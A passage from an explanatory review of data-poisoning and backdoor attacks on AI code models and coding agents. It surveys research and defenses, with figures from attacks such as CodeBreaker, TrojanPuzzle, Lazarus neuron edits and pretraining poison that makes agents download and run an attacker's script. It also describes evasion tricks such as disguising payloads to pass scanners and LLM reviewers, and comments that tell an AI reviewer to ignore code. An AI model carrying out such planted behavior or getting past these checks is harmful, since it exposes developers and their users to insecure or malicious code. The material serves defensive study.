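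Another kind of repair starts by reconstructing the trigger. For each output y that an attacker might want, the defender searches for a text t that pushes the model toward y when added to many clean inputs. If one output is much easier to reach than the others, it is probably the attacker's, and the defender can train the model to ignore t, a step called unlearning.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, tested defenses on models for defect detection, code search, summarization and repair. These models had only accidental backdoors, learned from patterns in normal training data. Unlearning was the only defense that worked consistently. It would be hard to apply to code completion because the defender has no short list of possible outputs to try.

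### Scanning the suggestions

Scanning suggestions in the editor requires no access to the model or its training data. Yan and colleagues treat it as decisive, while Aghakhani and colleagues leave it out because a payload need not be a security flaw. Which view applies depends on what the attacker plants. Scanning is clearly useful against known weaknesses, which nearly all the experiments planted, but it can't replace protecting the training data.

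Yan and colleagues built CodeBreaker to defeat this defense. They used three scanners (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) to guide the rewriting of the payloads, then tested the payloads on two others, SonarCloud and CodeQL. For each of 15 weaknesses, they produced 50 disguised versions. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions for every weakness it had a rule for. CodeQL did somewhat better, catching 38% of the versions for one weakness and 18% for another, but it caught none for eight of the 15. An attacker needs only one undetected version, so even a scanner that catches a third of them offers little protection if the attacker can test against it first.

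To test language models as reviewers, the researchers disguised 30 weaknesses more heavily. GPT-4 raised no relevant alert for 27 of them, partly because the researchers had rewritten the code specifically to get past it. Other models' results on the same code are a better test. Llama 3 caught one of the 30, and Gemini Advanced caught five.

In the three cases where GPT-4 raised a new alert, it flagged the disguise techniques. Yan and colleagues then tested it on harmless code that used the same techniques. It flagged all 20 snippets that used a common Python function for running text as code, and 13 of 20 that decoded harmless text. A team that rejected every flagged suggestion would lose a lot of good code, although it might reasonably want a person to review such code anyway.

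These reviewer models date from 2024 or earlier, so their miss rates are a poor guide to what current models would catch. Attackers can also use newer models to disguise insecure code and test the disguise.

### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, starts after an attack has succeeded. A user reports a malicious suggestion together with the code that led to it, and the company that trained the model searches its fine-tuning data for the cause in three steps:

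1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a "fingerprint" of the suggestion. This describes the unsafe behavior, gives a standard form of the code, and lists ways in which someone might disguise it.
2. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It scores a file by its most similar function, H(c, d) = maxᵢ sim(f(c), f(dᵢ)), where c is the malicious code, dᵢ is a function in file d, and f is the conversion. It keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
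3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

The main tests of CodeTracer, which searches for poison files, covered eight attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and three versions of CodeBreaker, and three security weaknesses in the suggested code. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poison files. The ten other methods tested missed between 17% and 100%, but several were designed for other problems, such as finding the document that misled a chatbot. Removing the files CodeTracer flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% of prompts to at most 3%. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

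The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.00, but that figure is rounded. CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, while most attacks planted only 20 poison files. In the plain cross-site scripting test, it flagged 40 clean files, about twice the number of poison files. Discarding a few dozen good files does a company almost no harm. But the flagged files can't show who planted the poison, since most of the people who wrote them would be innocent.

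Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer against two attacks that assume the attacker knows how it works. The first padded the malicious function with unrelated code to make it look less similar to the reported suggestion, and CodeTracer missed 5% of those files. The second added comments with instructions for the language model to ignore the adjacent code, and CodeTracer missed 2%. Both tests used only the cross-site scripting payload. Results were similar when other language models replaced GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, for example, CodeTracer missed at most 1% in the standard tests.

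The limit of 500 files would be too low for an attack like the one in 2021, which used 800 insecure files. A company can raise the limit. At 5,000 files, CodeTracer still missed no more than 4%, but the language model had more files to read. False reports are a harder problem, because an attacker could invent a bad suggestion to get someone else's files removed. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports. The search also can't begin until a user recognizes a suggestion as malicious, and users are least likely to notice the disguised payloads.

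## How exposed are the AI coding tools in use today?

In the experiments on insecure code, researchers trained or fine-tuned the models themselves, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. To harm a user of a commercial coding tool, poison would have to get into that tool's training, keep working despite far more clean data, and produce code that a person accepts or the tool runs. Researchers have studied each step, but usually with different models and payloads, so their success rates can't be combined into one estimate of risk.

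### Where poison could get in

Current coding tools use general language models. Companies pretrain these on text from across the web, then turn them into assistants through further stages called post-training. An attacker who wants to poison pretraining therefore doesn't have to use a code repository. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. Repositories are still an easy route. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who creates many open-source projects.

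Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and fewer outsiders can reach them. But companies often get this data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical such an attack would be. Some developers also train cheaper agents on recordings of a stronger agent at work. If the stronger agent browses the live web, anyone who controls a page it visits can influence the recordings.

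User feedback looks like a harder route. Many companies train models on judgments about which of two answers is better, and an attacker could submit misleading judgments if the company uses public ratings. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which poisoning less than about 5% of such judgments failed to create a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. On a widely used tool, a few fake accounts would probably supply far less than 5% of the judgments.

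An attacker can avoid these obstacles by uploading a finished model for others to download. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models fine-tuned to repair vulnerabilities. The models repair code correctly, but when it comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also add a harmless line that prints a message. The trigger is the project itself, which the models recognize from file paths and coding style. The training included other operating-system kernels as counterexamples, a method similar to the targeted attack of 2021, but here a defender has no fixed trigger text to search for. The author calls making such a model "very simple".

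This route mainly threatens people who run open models. Someone who uses a model on its developer's servers is exposed only if the poison reached the developer's training data or stored model.

### When the model runs code

A completion tool only suggests code, so the attacker has to wait for someone to accept the suggestion and release the program with the flaw still in it. A coding agent can edit files and run commands itself, so the payload can be an action that takes effect immediately, with whatever permissions the agent has, before anyone reviews the code.

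In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described this danger in two publications. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. They focus on post-training, where developers often build on other people's data and models.

Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had presented Lazarus, an attack that requires no training. The researchers edited fewer than ten neurons, the computing units of a neural network. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that they chose neurons that rarely activate and reprogrammed them to detect a trigger and output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date could make an AI agent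 download and run a program during a routine task. The attacker needs write access to the stored model, perhaps through a compromised account or development system. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

Since Lazarus relies on rarely active neurons, fine-pruning would be a natural repair to try.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) tests models with fine-tuned backdoors inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, widely used agent programs that connect a language model to a developer's files and terminal. The poisoned models were small versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, not the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply with their programs. The experiment is therefore relevant to developers who connect a downloaded model to such a program, but it isn't evidence that the companies' own models are poisoned.

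In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with much less access, who can only add documents to the web text used for pretraining. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to teach each model to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete tasks in a terminal. The payload was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can change what the planted command does at any time by replacing the script.

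The researchers compared two triggers. One was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which can appear naturally in a user's request. The other was a string of unusual characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Unusual characters as trigger |
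|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favors the attacker, although a widely used agent would give an attacker many attempts. The poisoned models produced false alarms on no more than 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and did about as well as clean models on standard tests.

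Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate was low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It rose once they learned that format. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, it then stayed between 91% and 93% through the remaining stages.

These results apply to poison that explains the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, as if documenting a normal procedure. When the poison consisted of example conversations instead, the largest model's rate with the file-path trigger was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can retain a stated fact after learning new ways to respond.

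However, the payload was a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent write subtle vulnerabilities suited to each project, which would be closer to the attacks in You Autocomplete Me and CodeBreaker. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model is very small by current standards.

### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

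To test whether a larger training set weakens the poison, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the TrojanPuzzle attack with the same 160 poison files among 160,000 files instead of 80,000. The attack worked about as well. But the test only doubled a fine-tuning set, and pretraining collections are far larger.

In a much bigger test, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents, and with three runs per setup they trained 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

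The number of poison documents thus mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests, on datasets that included 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

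None of these backdoors involved insecure code. An attacker who wants a particular vulnerability in a particular situation might need more poisoned data than one who wants gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but in the German experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that 250 documents would not always be enough. In a single training run of their largest model with a 0.1% poison rate, or about 500,000 poisoned documents, and the unusual characters as the trigger, the agent produced the command for 20.0% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, it did so for 1.4%. The difference from the gibberish result may be due to the harder payload or to the clean post-training, which the gibberish models never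 went through. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at these lower rates.

Clean data can even make poison more effective. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael, and never in tests that did not.

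The likely explanation is contrast. In the poison, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so training can link German to either one. The clean lists show that number requests alone don't lead to German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the planted behavior that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

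nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poison and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poison examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

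The experiments are broadly consistent with this. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. But the formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poison examples.

For code models, this matters most when a company checks data before using it. The company might fine-tune a test model on a suspicious batch of files, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing the batch with good code for the same task. The targeted attack of 2021 used secure counterexamples for a similar purpose, but the attacker had to supply them. It is unknown whether this would happen with insecure code, since Clarke and colleagues tested other behaviors and fine-tuned only two small models in their language-model experiments.

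### Do programmers accept the insecure code?

Oh and colleagues used a survey and a laboratory study to examine how developers respond to insecure suggestions. The survey received 238 valid responses from developers and computer science students, who often trusted AI-written code, especially from completion tools.

For the laboratory study, the researchers recruited 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, and divided them into three groups. One group used a poisoned completion tool, another used a poisoned tool that writes whole pieces of code from a description, and the third used no AI tool. Each developer had three programming tasks, involving AES encryption, a database query and a lookup of an internet address.

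Developers using the tool that generated whole pieces of code accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, and their programs were vulnerable in 70% to 100% of tasks. With the completion tool, programs were vulnerable in 30% to 80% of tasks. Survey respondents had trusted completion tools more, but the generation tool led to vulnerable programs more often. Oh et al. think generation tools encourage people to copy code without examining it.

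The high acceptance rates are fairly direct evidence that users' own review is a weak defense. The comparison with the group that had no tool is harder to interpret, because no group used an unpoisoned AI tool. Some of the difference could come from relying on any assistant, and Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with an ordinary AI tool also wrote less secure code. The groups were also small, averaging ten people each.

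In a smaller study of the CodeBreaker attack by Yan and colleagues, nine of ten participants accepted at least one payload. That fits the other results, but the participants used the poisoned and clean models on different tasks, so the study can't isolate the effect of the poison.

In both studies, people looked at individual suggestions. An agent may change many files before anyone reads the result, so acceptance rates could be quite different.

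### Malicious code from models in use

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) found that production models sometimes write code containing malicious web addresses. The models probably learned these addresses from training data. If so, harmful material from the web can pass through a company's filters and reappear in a finished product.

The models could have learned the scammers' addresses even if nobody tried to poison the training data. Scammers publish their addresses widely to attract visitors, and a program that collects web pages for training will pick up some of them. To establish deliberate poisoning, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a group of planted documents that pair an address with a particular coding task.

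A single insecure suggestion is very weak evidence of poisoning, because coding assistants make many such mistakes without it. Oh and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable, in scenarios chosen for their security risks. An attacker's payload could easily pass for one of these ordinary mistakes.

### Easier ways to attack a developer

An attacker may not need to poison the training data. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes an attack that uses only a completion model's inputs and outputs, so even a model trained entirely on trustworthy data is vulnerable. The attacker does need some way to change the victim's input, which data poisoning does not require.

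Attacking these tools with conventional malware is easier still. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents appeared on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. They stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's automation service as soon as Python started. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyzed an editor extension that used the name of a popular coding agent and gave the attacker lasting remote access.

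These attacks work within minutes, and the attacker can see whether they succeeded. Someone who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a model to appear, without knowing whether the company used the files. A thief who wants passwords is better off using the package. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker who wants to reach many developers through a tool they already trust, or to target one company with a trigger found only in its code.

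### Checking the source and limiting the damage

Hu and colleagues recommend that model makers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. They doubt that filtering alone will be enough, because their poison reads like normal documentation and a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that companies should also test models trained on the full mixture of data. They also propose, but haven't tested, removing features that identify where each example came from, such as unusual templates, since these can become triggers.

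Anyone who downloads a model should know who made it and whether someone has changed it since. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files, which can run when someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the model's parameters. Malware scanners can find the malware, but a learned backdoor contains no malicious program for them to detect.

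Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's advice for the second problem is to compare each checkpoint with the original model before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters broadly, whereas the Lazarus edits make large changes in a few places, which advanced AI agents can spot. This comparison would probably be less useful against a backdoor added by fine-tuning, as in the AISLE experiment, because those changes may look like ordinary training. It can't help if the original model learned the backdoor in pretraining.

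Developers can limit what an agent does, whatever the source of the backdoor. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues also consider checks on the agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Such controls could stop an agent from downloading an attacker's script.

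An AI coding tool can still use a weak encryption mode, such as ECB, in a file that it has permission to edit, so the project still needs code review and security testing before release. Oh and colleagues also recommend fuzzing, or running a program on many unusual inputs to find failures. Fuzzing can expose some flaws that a reviewer misses, but a program that encrypts data with ECB runs normally, so a reviewer or a scanner has to recognize the bad choice in the code.
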